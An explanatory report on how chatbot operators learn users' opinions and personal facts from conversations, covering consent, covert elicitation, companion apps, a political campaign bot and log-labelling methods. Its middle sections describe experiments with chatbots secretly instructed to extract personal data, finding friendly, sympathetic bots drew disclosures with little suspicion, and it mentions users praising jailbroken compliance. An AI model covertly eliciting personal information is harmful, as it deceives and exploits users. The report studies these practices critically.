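# Learning What Users Value from Chatbot Conversations Without Asking Them

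## Surveys, product chats and hidden questions

People tell AI chatbots a lot about what they like, want and believe, mostly while doing something else, such as drafting a letter or chatting to pass the time. The companies that run the chatbots can store these conversations, infer users' opinions and wishes from them, and use the results to adjust a product or train the next model. Pollsters and market researchers have long gathered the same kind of information through surveys, whose respondents know they are taking part. Learning from conversations removes the need for a questionnaire, but the company may misread its users or act without their consent, and outsiders can rarely check either.

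Denise, an invented user, is 34 and does the accounts for a garden centre. She sometimes chats for fun with a companion bot, a chatbot sold as a friend or partner. One evening she complains that her rent has gone up again and adds that a cap on rents is plain common sense. The bot replies with sympathy and later asks whether she will vote in the council election. She writes that she probably won't, because none of the candidates ever mentions housing. She also says she would give up some of her pay to stop working Saturdays. Then she taps a heart on one of the bot's jokes.

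*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. They said they discussed ordinary topics with it, including work (53%), entertainment (40%), personal finances (35%) and politics (19%), and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive.

By morning the company could have a chat log of all this, meaning the stored conversation and any reactions the user gave. The company behind Replika, a real companion app, says the data it collects include the messages users send and receive and the facts they give about their lives, and that it learns their interests and preferences over time. According to Replika's help page *Profile Information*, the bot usually remembers a user's hobbies and the friends or family they mention, and users can open this memory and delete entries. The record may start before the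 first chat. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) tested five popular companion apps and found that signing up for Replika involved a lengthy survey about the user's desires and mental health.

Software could also add entries that Denise never typed, such as "favours rent control", "unlikely to vote" and "puts free time above money". These are guesses, but they could be useful to the company immediately, without training new models. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) lists personalised replies, memory, recommended content and targeted advertising among the current uses of such data. Not every company uses chat text in all these ways. Replika, for example, states that its advertising partners never collect the content of conversations.

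### Preferences, values and elicitation

A preference is wanting one thing more than another, as when Denise would rather have Saturdays off than be paid to work them. A value is a lasting view of what matters or is right. If Denise thinks nobody should lose a home because a landlord wants more money, and still thinks so after her own rent has come down, she holds a value. Her irritation tonight could come from that value or just from the letter on her doormat.

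A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked. A revealed preference is what an observer infers a person wants from their behaviour. If Denise had turned down two Saturday shifts, her employer could have inferred her preference without being told. Chat logs blur this distinction because most of what people do in a chat is write. Denise put her view of rent caps into words without being asked, so a company that records it as her opinion is interpreting her behaviour. The two kinds of evidence can also disagree. Tran and colleagues' survey respondents reported less sexual role-play and creative work with chatbots than studies of recorded chats have found. This may be a gap between stated and revealed preferences, though the recorded chats came from other users.

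Some answers have no preference behind them. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite Converse's 1964 study of public opinion, which found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave answers that bore little relation to each other. They say that when a preference is genuine, the person tends to give the same answer later and under a different but equivalent wording, and the answer tends to predict what they choose and fit their related attitudes. Denise's remark about rent caps might pass all of these tests, but we can't tell from one evening's chat.

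Elicitation means getting a person to express a preference, opinion or value, whether by asking a question or in some other way. The bot's question about the election is an example. Denise volunteered her first complaint about the rent, so that does not count, although a sympathetic reply that keeps her talking might. Elicitation is covert when the person does not know that someone is gathering their views, or does not know why.

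Informed consent is free agreement by a person who understands what a company or researcher collects and how they will use it. ICC/Esomar (2025), the international code for market and opinion research, defines it similarly and adds that the agreement must be specific. Denise agreed freely when she ticked a box to install the app, but the tick is poor evidence of what she understood. This gap between agreeing and understanding matters most for secondary use, which means using data for a purpose other than the one the person provided it for.

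### The same questions in a survey

Suppose instead that a polling firm had phoned Denise and she had agreed to answer some questions about rent, voting and work.

| | Survey with consent | Denise's chat |
|---|---|---|
| Does she know that someone is studying her? | Yes, before the first question | Only if she has read the terms and has them in mind |
| Does anyone state the purpose? | Yes, in general terms, at the start | In policy documents, often in very broad words |
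| Are the questions fixed? | Usually: same wording, same order | No, they depend on what she has just written |
| Who is in the sample? | People drawn from a population that the researcher defines | Whoever uses the app |
| Can she refuse? | Yes, the whole survey or any one question | She can change the subject; refusing later use depends on the company |
| Does anyone publish the methods? | Yes, if the results are public | Only if the company chooses to |

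The survey column describes good practice, which real surveys sometimes fall short of. Even the professional rules deliberately don't require full openness. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), which sets the standard for American pollsters, forbids misleading claims about why a study exists. It lets researchers withhold details that would bias the answers, as long as they admit to withholding something if a participant asks. A participant who asks at least knows that there is a study and that she has not heard everything about it.

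Fixed wording makes answers comparable. A pollster can say that 60% of people favour a rent cap only if they all answered much the same question. AAPOR members therefore publish the exact wording and anything before it that might have influenced the replies. If a chatbot conducts the interview, they also publish its instructions. Denise's chatbot sympathised with her about her landlord before asking about the election. A user who had been complaining about taxes would have come to the same question in a different mood, and the bot might not have asked it at all. Combining their answers would give a figure that is hard to interpret.

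Sampling raises a similar difficulty. In a probability sample, every member of a known list has a known chance of selection, which lets a pollster generalise and state a margin of error. Many surveys instead use volunteers from online panels, and AAPOR requires pollsters to disclose this. An app's logs are closer to a volunteer panel, and the people who talk to the chatbot most also contribute the most data.

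Denise can decline to discuss the election, just as she could on the telephone, but she may not be able to keep chatting while refusing the use of what she writes. In *The Governance of Intimacy*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026) read the policies of six romantic companion services, three Western and three Chinese. All six collected conversations, but only three offered any way to refuse their use for training, and Replika was not among them.

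The last row of the table explains why outsiders learn little about what companies find in their chat logs. Pollsters who publish a result have a duty to explain publicly how they got it, and AAPOR members expect to share the underlying data, with identities removed, so that others can check the claim. A company that studies its logs to improve its own product may never publish a result, and so may never have one to explain. Its privacy policy describes what it may do with users' words, but not what it has concluded about the users. Even the permitted uses are hard to establish. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 28 documents, six of them for OpenAI alone, to learn how six American developers use chats, and still could report only that the companies "appear to" train on them.

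But surveys also have a disadvantage, which Ghafouri and colleagues point out: people without an opinion often make one up for an interviewer, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Denise brought up rent caps without being asked, which is some reason to think the subject matters to her.

### Four degrees of covertness

Most chatbot products fall somewhere in the wide range between a telephone poll and an outright trick. It helps to divide that range into four degrees.

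The most open method is the announced interview, in which people know before they start that someone wants their views, and why. A chatbot can conduct this kind of interview. Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, uses AI to interview people and tells them beforehand how it plans to use their responses.

The next case is disclosed use, where a person comes for help or companionship and the product's terms say that the company may also use the conversation, for instance to train models. Denise could have learned this if she had read the terms.

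Unexpected secondary use occurs when the company uses a conversation for a purpose the person would not have expected, even if its terms permit it. Suppose the company analyzed its users' remarks about the council election to decide how its next model should talk about politics. Denise, who thought she was complaining about her landlord, would probably be surprised that her remarks had influenced that decision.

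The most covert method is concealed elicitation, in which someone designs a conversation to draw out views and hides that aim. The FBI's *Elicitation Techniques* uses "elicitation" on its own in roughly this narrow sense, for collecting information "without raising suspicion that specific facts are being sought". Denise would have encountered it if the company had set the bot to steer every chat that month towards the election and pass the question off as small talk.

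Most commercial chat logs fall under disclosed use or unexpected secondary use, and deliberate concealment is the exception. The main support for this is King and colleagues' conclusion that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all seem to train on consumer chats by default. They read the policies as of May 2025 and included a change that Anthropic announced that August. Companion apps' policies can be even vaguer. Rauh and colleagues found that two of the five they studied, Linky's and Nomi's, allowed data to be used for "any purpose". These findings are about documents, so the claim about most chat logs is an inference, not a count of conversations.

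Whether a use of chat data is unexpected depends on the user as much as on the company, since even a disclosed use can shock someone who did not read the clause describing it. Users of companion chatbots seem especially likely to be shocked. *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (2026) describes users who worry more about secondary use as they come to treat their chats much like a diary. But the paper draws on users' online posts, and people who post about privacy are presumably more worried than most.

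Tran and colleagues showed each of their 300 respondents 30 short scenarios in which someone shared the respondent's ChatGPT conversations, and varied the details at random. The stated purpose ranged from improving the user's experience to training future models, personalising advertising and fighting terrorism, and it made no detectable difference to how appropriate people found the sharing. Not being informed lowered the ratings by about four points, against an average of 38 out of 100. Ratings were about the same whether people were only told about the collection or were asked first. Hypothetical scenarios may understate how people feel when they find out about a real use of their own words, but the result is a reason not to assume that users object to a new purpose in itself.

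There is less evidence on concealed elicitation. Neither the policy studies nor the app tests document a commercial chatbot built to hide a research aim, but a company would be unlikely to mention one in its privacy policy, and Rauh and colleagues tried each app only briefly, as a new user. The closest example they describe is a "diary" that Replika presents as the bot's own. Some of its entries seem to nudge the user towards certain topics and more personal disclosure. They discuss such features as ways to keep people using and paying for an app, and do not allege a hidden study of opinion. There is also a commercial reason to expect little concealment, because a company whose terms already allow it to use nearly everything has little to gain from it.

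### Why alignment researchers want the data

Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems act as people intend, also want chat logs, because the paid raters who help train chatbots may not share the priorities of ordinary users. Chatbots usually learn what people prefer through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to write replies that the second model scores highly. Paid raters do much of the comparing, and the major companies employ them full-time, according to *Users as Annotators* (2025). Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, who trained a model on users' own reactions, argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) that expert raters follow written guidelines, while users have their own goals and values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic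 Monoculture* (2025) notes that "preference" data often follow an external rubric rather than the raters' own taste, and the project behind it had to tell its 3,603 hired annotators to go by personal opinion only. Denise, who put a heart on the bot's joke, has never seen a rubric and is one of the users the bot was supposed to please. Reactions like hers may be unreliable, because users have neither an incentive nor an obligation to judge consistently, as *Users as Annotators* concedes. But paid raters can be inconsistent too. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on what was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

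## How a chatbot draws out opinions and personal facts

Denise would probably not have mentioned the council election if the bot hadn't asked. Chatbots can draw people out in several ways, most of which human interviewers and good listeners also use. They can ask follow-up questions, respond with apparent empathy, say something about themselves, play a character, refer back to earlier conversations, or be useful or fun enough that people keep talking. The operator, whoever sets up the bot and receives the logs, benefits from all of these whether or not it planned to study anyone. Most experiments have tested several techniques together, so we know more about whether they work than about which matters most.

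### Follow-up questions

The simplest technique is to ask an open question and then follow up on the answer. If the bot had asked Denise what she would do with a free Saturday and why, she would have taken the questions for ordinary curiosity. The operator would have learned the reason for her preference, which a checkbox wouldn't have shown.

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2020) tested this for a market research firm that wanted gamers' opinions of two video game trailers. A recruitment company split a pool of American gamers at random, sending half a link to a web form and half a link to a chatbot. Of these, 300 completed the form and 282 completed the chatbot survey. The questions had the same wording and order in both, and most were open, such as what people liked about a trailer. The chatbot also reacted to the answers, asked for more when an answer lacked detail,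 and sometimes asked why.

Two researchers then scored 5,238 free-text answers to nine of the questions, without knowing which version each came from. They gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points each for relevance, clarity and specificity. They multiplied the three scores and added up the results for each person, so the maximum was 72. Multiplying makes the scale strict. The answer "I love it, it looks interesting" got 0 for specificity, so it scored 0 overall. The chatbot surveys averaged 27.3, compared with 21.7 for the forms.

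A second measure, informativeness, scored rarer words higher. A word with frequency F in ordinary English adds log₂(1/F) bits, so a word that appears once in every 1,024 words adds 10 bits. The chatbot surveys averaged 283 bits and the forms 204. Much of the difference comes from longer answers. The bit scores correlated at 0.84 with the number of words, and people wrote about 90 words for the chatbot and 64 on the form.

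The chatbot asked each person for more detail 2.9 times on average, and people supplied it 71% of the time. They answered 89% of its further questions about what they had said. Only 7 of the 282 chatbot surveys contained nothing relevant, compared with 27 of the 300 forms.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Of the eligible people who opened the survey, 54% finished the chatbot version and only 24% finished the form, so the groups compared were no longer random halves of the pool. Many participants had never taken a survey like this and may have enjoyed the novelty. Four of the seven authors worked for Juji, the company that made the chatbot. Xiao and colleagues also say they cannot separate the effect of the follow-up questions from that of the bot's other social skills.

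### Empathy and returned confidences

When Denise's bot writes that another rent increase must be exhausting, she sees sympathy, and the operator may get a longer and franker account of her finances. Interviews suggest that this can work even on people who do not believe the bot has feelings. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 American users, most of whom did not think an AI could share their emotions or care about them. They still said they had told chatbots sensitive things they would otherwise have kept to themselves, because the bot seemed to understand their situation in depth and was helpful. The study included only people who had already perceived empathy in a chatbot, so it does not show how common this is.

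A bot can also encourage users to talk about their feelings by talking about its own first, since people tend to return a confidence. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a paper about memory in AI companions, summarises a three-week study by Lee and colleagues in which a chatbot's disclosures about itself led participants to disclose more deeply. Replika's "diary" may have a similar effect. Reciprocating feels fair partly because confiding in someone carries some risk for a person, but a bot risks nothing, and its operator can have it confide in every user.

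Something similar may have happened in the gaming survey. The chatbot introduced itself and then asked people to describe themselves in two or three sentences. Of those people, 33% gave personal details such as their age or marital status, compared with 16% of those who saw the same question on the form. Xiao and colleagues suggest that reciprocity explains the difference, but they did not test it separately.

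### Blunt and friendly bots compared

The best evidence on deliberate data gathering comes from a randomised experiment with 502 people. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) built 12 chatbots by combining three language models with four ways of behaving. One kind was an ordinary chatbot, and the other three had instructions to collect personal data. The blunt bot asked for it directly. The helpful bot dealt with the user's request first and then asked. The friendly bot also offered sympathy, stories about other people's experiences and assurances of confidentiality.

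Each participant talked to one bot about anything they liked. They had agreed to a study of their experience with a chatbot and learned the study's full purpose only afterwards, when they could withdraw their data. The experiment therefore used covert elicitation itself, although it had ethical approval.

Software counted the personal details in each conversation, using 103 categories that ranged from hobbies to bank cards. Most counts were close to zero with the ordinary bot. The blunt and helpful bots collected the most, with no significant difference between them. The friendly bot collected significantly less than those two but significantly more than the ordinary one. People gave their age, hobbies and country most often, and details about their health and income less often.

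Zhan and colleagues also gave 50 other people an optional form that promised a more personal chat in exchange for their details. Only 12 filled in any of it, whereas 79 of the 83 people in the two most productive chatbot groups disclosed something. The comparison slightly favors the chatbots, because the form had a button for skipping all the questions, while someone talking to a bot has to keep ignoring or refusing them. The answers also differed in kind. One person wrote on the form that they liked country music, while another, who had asked the friendly bot for honeymoon advice, told it that their mother opposed the marriage.

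The friendly bot aroused the least suspicion of the three designed to collect personal data, though it asked for such data about as often as the blunt and helpful bots. People rated it about as trustworthy as the ordinary bot and were no more likely to find its questions irrelevant or unjustified. Participants' comments suggest that its questions fitted the conversation better. One user of a helpful bot wanted advice on changing jobs and expected to be asked about skills, but the bot asked for a name and an age. A user of a blunt bot wrote, "I felt like I was being interrogated". Nobody reported discomfort with the friendly bot, although a few found its stories artificial. Its promises of confidentiality may also have reassured people, but the experiment did not test their effect separately.

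Suspicion also affected whether people gave false details. Zhan and colleagues checked some answers against the recruitment platform's records and confirmed that 40 people had done so. Of these, 33 had talked to the blunt or helpful bots and only four to the friendly one. An operator that wants usable data might therefore choose the friendly bot even though it collects less.

### Does probing increase trust?

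A smaller experiment seems to go further, because its participants sometimes gave higher trust ratings to a more manipulative bot. For *Power of Words*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) recruited 84 people in China, mainly university students with technical backgrounds. Each had nine conversations about study, work and everyday life. Every bot secretly tried to obtain personal information, and some used additional persuasive strategies that a baseline bot did not.

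Bots seeking a particular kind of information obtained it in 61.7% of conversations with the strategies and 20.2% without them, which the paper's abstract reports as a "205.4% increase". People revealed some kind of personal information in 97.3% of conversations with the strategies and 54.8% without them, though nobody checked whether it was true. They talked most readily about their lifestyle, but the bots sometimes obtained information of the kind used to prove identity.

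The chatbot that adapted its approach to each user earned significantly more trust than the baseline when it collected personal information in general, but not when it sought specific information. Because the baseline bot was also probing, this experiment can't show that people trust a probing bot more than an honest one. The 502-person experiment did include an ordinary bot, and people trusted the friendly data-gathering bot about as much.

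The numbers also call for some caution, because 84 people across 14 combinations of strategy and goal is about six per combination. Zhang and colleagues also give a second baseline success rate of 32.7%, without explaining how it differs from the 20.2%. Against that second baseline, the adaptive bot's 73.3% is a 124% increase. The participants' explanations may be more useful than the exact percentages. Many assumed that the bot needed the information to help them properly, and one found it hard to refuse because the bot seemed so enthusiastic.

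### A persona: Netanyahu's campaign bot

A persona gives the user somebody to talk to, with a name, a face and a manner, and the operator benefits from any trust or affection the user feels for that character. This doesn't always work. Xiao and colleagues cite research by Sannon and colleagues in which people were less willing to tell a personified chatbot about sensitive matters such as money or health worries. But a campaign can give its chatbot the identity of someone its audience already admires.

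Benjamin Netanyahu's campaign used a Facebook Messenger chatbot to draw out users' opinions and personal facts during Israel's two elections of 2019. Ben-David and Carmi (2024), in *Dark Cycles*, followed the bot from its launch in January until after the September vote, using two research accounts. They posed as a keen supporter with one and tried different answers with the other to see where they led.

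In March 2019 Netanyahu's page ran 67 versions of an advertisement asking people to tell him privately which election issues were most pressing. A button opened a chat with the bot, which used his profile picture and wrote as "Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu". It said it needed the user's help, sent videos of his working day, and asked whether the user had voted for his party, Likud, and intended to do so again. Users saw what looked like private messages from the candidate, but the campaign could collect their voting intentions and link them to their Facebook profiles.

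The conversation was rather one-sided. When the researchers wrote to the bot first, it replied only that it would be in touch soon. Some of its questions allowed only one opinion. It asked whether the user would vote for a candidate supported by Iran, then offered three buttons that all meant no. Such a question can't measure opinion, and probably wasn't meant to. Ben-David and Carmi think the repetition was meant to get users into the habit of agreeing.

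The answers about voting seem to have affected whom the bot contacted later. As each election approached, the bot contacted only the research account that had promised its vote, and asked it to start canvassing. It supplied a script and the telephone numbers of strangers, then asked whether each person supported Netanyahu, opposed him or was undecided, so the campaign was also collecting the political opinions of people who had never used the bot. In July it had also requested the personal data of friends and relatives who supported Likud.

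This case falls somewhere between unexpected secondary use and concealed elicitation. Users had opened a chat from a politician's page, and most could presumably guess why his party wanted to know how they would vote. They had less reason to expect that their replies would influence who was recruited to report on other voters, or that a script was writing the candidate's messages.

The authorities did intervene, but over what the bot sent out. Facebook suspended it for 24 hours in September after a canvassing script incited hostility towards Arabs. On election day, the Central Elections Committee had it suspended for another five hours after it published polling figures at a time when this is illegal. Ben-David and Carmi disclose that Ben-David was among the petitioners to the committee. They could not find out how many people used the bot or whether it changed any votes. The case is good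 evidence of what such a bot can be built to do, even without a language model, but not of how well it works.

### Continuity across sessions

The campaign bot also contacted people repeatedly, starting 29 conversations during the first campaign and 19 during the second. Companion apps can keep doing this for longer than a campaign lasts. If Denise's bot asked next week whether her landlord had relented, it would seem to her like a friend who remembered. The operator would get an update and a chance to learn whether her opinion of rent caps had changed.

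In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026), Sumida, Saeki and colleagues had 24 students talk to a voice bot for about five minutes a day over ten sessions. Each conversation after the first opened with a reference to an earlier one. When students rated the bot's memory higher, they tended to say in the next session that they felt more comfortable discussing personal matters.

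This fits the idea that being remembered encourages disclosure, but the evidence is only suggestive. Half of the "memory" score came from a question about whether the bot understood the students, not whether it remembered what they said. The outcome was how comfortable students said they felt, not how much they disclosed, and every student had a bot with a memory, so there was no comparison with a bot that lacked one. The influence also seems to run both ways, since students who already felt familiar with the bot, or comfortable confiding in it, later rated its memory more highly.

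People may tell a bot something without wanting it to remember and bring up the subject later. *Before Bringing It Up* distinguishes between keeping information and having permission to use it in a particular way. Denise might be glad if the bot asked about her landlord on Tuesday evening but dislike the same question in the middle of a joke, or she might not want to discuss the subject again at all. The distinction matters at least as much for uses of the information that she never sees.

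### Entertainment and help

People also keep talking because they get something out of it. In the gaming survey, the chatbot version took 24 minutes on average and the form 18, although participants received nothing extra for the additional time. Of the 193 people who left a comment about the chatbot, 183 were positive, and some sounded attached to it. One wrote, "You are my new best friend Juji!" Liking the chatbot did not noticeably make people kinder about the games it asked them to judge. On a five-point scale of interest in buying the first game, the chatbot group averaged 3.76 and the form group 3.73, and the two groups' averages for the second game were equal.

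Unburdening oneself can also be rewarding. *Before Bringing It Up* cites an experiment by Ho and colleagues in which emotional disclosure had similar effects whether people believed they were talking to a chatbot or a person. Trained humans wrote all the replies, so the experiment tested the effect of that belief, not how well a chatbot can listen.

Help may be the reward that draws out the most information, because the bot often needs that information to provide it. Someone who wants a household budget has to say what they earn, and a better description of the problem usually gets a better answer. The user sees a useful service, while the operator receives facts along with the reason they matter, sometimes without the bot asking a question. Because help often does require personal details, users also find it harder to recognise when a bot asks for too many. The participants in China who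 thought the bot needed their details to help them were being sensible, and with an honest assistant they would often have been right.

### The same techniques in an honest interview

Whether these techniques are covert depends on what the person knows about their use. The gaming chatbot used praise, follow-up questions and a friendly persona, but it began by saying that it was an AI and wanted to learn people's thoughts on new games. Those who continued knew that someone was gathering their opinions, and roughly why. A doctor who listens warmly and asks good questions uses several of the same techniques, and most patients would be worse off without them.

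A transcript may therefore not be enough to identify covert elicitation. Denise's chat would look the same whether the bot asked about the council election as small talk or as part of a plan to survey her neighbourhood. To tell which it was, an outsider would need to see the bot's instructions and find out what the company did with her answer.

An honest opening message may still leave out some of what a chatbot will learn about people. The gamers had come to discuss trailers, and many went on to describe their jobs, families and homes. Near the end, the chatbot used their answers to infer each person's player type, such as "social gamer", and the researchers looked for links between these types and interest in buying the games. The opening message had not mentioned this. The chatbot did tell people their type and ask whether the description was right. They rated its accuracy at 4.55 out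 of 5 on average, though people may be inclined to accept a pleasant description of themselves.

Someone who has been chatting happily for twenty minutes may have stopped thinking about who will read their answers. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a survey bot could warn people not to give details that identify them, show them what it has gathered and let them limit its use. They acknowledge that people might then remove or obscure information the survey needs.

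## How chat logs become records of what users want

Suppose Denise also asks her bot for help with a letter to her landlord. It writes five long paragraphs, she replies "shorter", and she sends the second version. Months later, someone at the company presents a slide headed "Users prefer shorter answers", and her message is part of the evidence. To get from the message to the slide, the company has to store the conversation, remove identifying details, have a language model label what happened, count the labels across many users and interpret the total.

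### From one conversation to a claim

OpenAI's study *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) followed most of these steps. It drew about 1.1 million stored conversations at random and took one message from each. It excluded users who had opted out of model training, gave their age as under 18 or weren't logged in, along with conversations that users had deleted. A tool called Privacy Filter then removed personal details, which in Denise's case would include her landlord's name. Finally, language models sorted the messages, which none of the researchers saw, into categories that the researchers had defined in written instructions. One set of categories separated asking for information, wanting a task done, and expressing a view or feeling.

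Anthropic's system, Clio, groups conversations by similarity, without a fixed list of categories (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). A model first summarises one aspect of each conversation, such as the task, and leaves out private information. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers, and groups those that are close together. A model then gives each group a title, so Denise's chat might go in "Help writing letters to landlords". Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any whose description still contains private details. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

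An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private data in the final groups, but Tamkin and colleagues say that no single layer of protection is perfect and that formal privacy guarantees are hard to apply to written descriptions. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about extracting private information from the output of such systems, which is another reason not to assume that removing names guarantees privacy. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it switches off the minimum group size and the final check, and authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts.

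The accuracy of the labels depends on what they describe. In a test on 19,476 artificial chats whose topics were known, Clio recovered the right broad category 94% of the time. Opinions and feelings seem harder to label. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan with the same main title, compared a model's labels with a researcher's for 194 conversations. The model was right 88% of the time about whether a conversation concerned work, coursework or personal matters. But only 35% of the conversations it labelled as expressing a view or feeling belonged in that category, which is where a company would look first for users' opinions.

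Human readers also disagree about how to label messages. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) compared a model's labels on 560 messages with those of three human raters. The model matched the majority of raters 77.9% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other only slightly more than the model agreed with them. Labels for rare and serious content can be much less accurate than the average. Researchers read all 133 messages that the model had marked as showing a user's violent thoughts and confirmed 82 of them.

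Even perfect labels wouldn't justify the slide's recommendation. Suppose the company looks at a million replies and finds 3,000 requests for something shorter and 1,000 for something longer. It has learned that three quarters of the requests about length were for less, but the other 996,000 replies drew no such request. The counts also depend on how long the bot's answers were. If they had been very brief, the same users might have asked for more detail, and the company would have recommended longer answers. Denise's wish for a short letter tells us little about how much she would like to read about tenancy law.

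### Explicit signals

An explicit signal is a deliberate rating of a reply, such as a thumbs-up or the heart Denise gave the bot's joke. The heart is attached to a particular reply and leaves little doubt that she liked something. But it doesn't show whether she liked the joke itself or was just glad of the company. She also had no second joke to compare it with.

A bigger problem is that most people never rate anything. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez et al., 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It also cites earlier research suggesting that people become less satisfied with a service that keeps asking them for ratings. A company can train on the few ratings it gets, as Meta has done with hearts, but to learn about everyone else it has to look at their ordinary behavior.

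### Implicit feedback in the next message

Implicit feedback is evidence of a user's satisfaction inferred from what they write or do next, rather than from a rating. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied the written kind. They used five categories, one positive and four negative, that Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend had proposed a year earlier. The right-hand column shows what Denise might have written about her letter.

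| Category | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | Approves of the reply | "Perfect, thanks" |
| Rephrasing | Makes the same request in other words | "Write my landlord a brief note about the rent" |
| Correction without instructions | Points out that the reply was wrong | "That's not what I meant" |
| Correction with instructions | Also explains how to fix it | "Shorter" |
| Request for clarification | Asks for information that was missing | "How much notice does he have to give me?" |

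The last category shows how much interpretation this takes. Denise might ask about notice because the letter should have mentioned it, or because a good letter made her think of it.

Liu and colleagues took their conversations from two public collections. LMSYS comes from a website where people try out and compare chatbots, and WildChat from a service that gave people free access to OpenAI's models in return for their logs. Earlier labelling of the LMSYS conversations had covered only some of the messages. Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations (75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat) "densely", considering every user message after the first.

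Two people independently labelled about 54 of the conversations. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.70 for whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 for whether it was positive, negative or neither, and 0.60 for the full set of categories. These scores are fairly good for this kind of judgement.

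By their definition, feedback is common. It appeared in 43 of 74 second messages in LMSYS and 30 of 34 in WildChat. From the fifth message onwards, the figures were 24 of 25 and 85 of 86. Most of it was negative, and praise was rare. This could make the chatbots look worse than they are, because people often leave once they get what they want and keep writing when they don't. The categories may also be broad enough to include much of the ordinary back-and-forth of getting something done.

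### How much feedback a detector finds

Nobody can label millions of conversations by hand, so Liu and colleagues also asked a language model to do it. On the densely labelled conversations, 61.1% of the messages the model flagged contained feedback (its precision), and it flagged 35.9% of the real feedback (its recall).

If a set of chats contains 100 real instances of feedback, the detector finds about 36 of them and misses about 64. Those 36 make up 61.1% of the messages it flags, so the company's list of user reactions would contain about 59 messages (36 / 0.611), about 23 of them false alarms. If blunt messages like "shorter" are easier to detect than polite hints, the list will also overstate how often people ask for brevity.

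Some of the other figures are worse. The detector was right only 41.6% of the time when deciding whether a message contained feedback, which is worse than guessing at random. Yet it was right 55.4% of the time when it also had to separate positive feedback from negative. A correct answer to the second question includes a correct answer to the first, so the two figures presumably come from different sets of answers. It would be unwise to rely on the exact percentages.

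The detector was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 that newer ones ought to outperform. The newer results are still modest, although they come from a harder test. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. The detectors had to identify which of 824 user messages followed such a reply, and 17.8% did. The score was roughly a detector's average precision (the share of flagged messages that were correct) as it flagged more messages, so flagging at random would score 17.8%. GPT-5.1, which is newer but no longer the latest model, scored about 26% when it saw only the user's message. The best methods scored about 33%.

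GPT-5.1 did worse, at about 20%, when it was also given the chatbot's previous reply. In one case, a user getting help with programming moved on to another piece of code, and the model misclassified the change of subject as dissatisfaction. Some methods improved when they could compare a message with the user's previous one. For example, one user asked for an Instagram bio for an Apple Watch shop, then replied "SHORTER" to the chatbot's attempt, and the sudden change in style was a useful clue.

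Liu and colleagues tested whether a model agrees with people who read the conversation, while Saito and colleagues tested whether it agrees with the user, who may have been annoyed without showing it. Current models often miss unstated signals in other tests too. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) reports results for 16 models on a small set of WildChat messages containing what it calls implicit conflicts, as opposed to explicit revisions. On average, the models responded correctly only 20% of the time.

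### What praise and complaints are about

Users sometimes praise replies that a chatbot should not learn to imitate. Liu and colleagues used their detector to collect 3,000 user prompts from each of two chat collections: 1,000 that led to praise, 1,000 that led to negative feedback and 1,000 chosen at random. They scored all 6,000 for toxicity with an automatic tool. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. When the researchers read some of them, they found that users tended to praise the chatbot for going along with an improper request. Some users were "jailbreaking", or trying to talk the model out of its safety rules, and used praise to encourage it.

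The prompts that earned praise were, on average, the worst written in LMSYS but the best written in WildChat, perhaps because people there were pleased when the bot handled a difficult and specific request. Refusals don't explain the complaints either, since less than 3% of replies in every group were refusals. The detector's many mistakes carry over into these comparisons, so small differences in toxicity are weak evidence at best. The examples of praised jailbreaks are more convincing because a person read them.

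Liu and colleagues then tried to learn from the complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to prompts that had drawn negative feedback, either from scratch or with the user's complaint in view. They trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on these answers, using 20,000 conversations for each version. For comparison, they also trained on new answers to randomly chosen prompts. The table gives their results for WildChat. MT-Bench has 80 short two-part questions written by people, and WildBench has longer, more complex requests from real users. A language model scored the answers on both, and higher scores are better.

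| Training answers | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Random prompts, written from scratch | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| Prompts with complaints, written from scratch | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Prompts with complaints, using the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |
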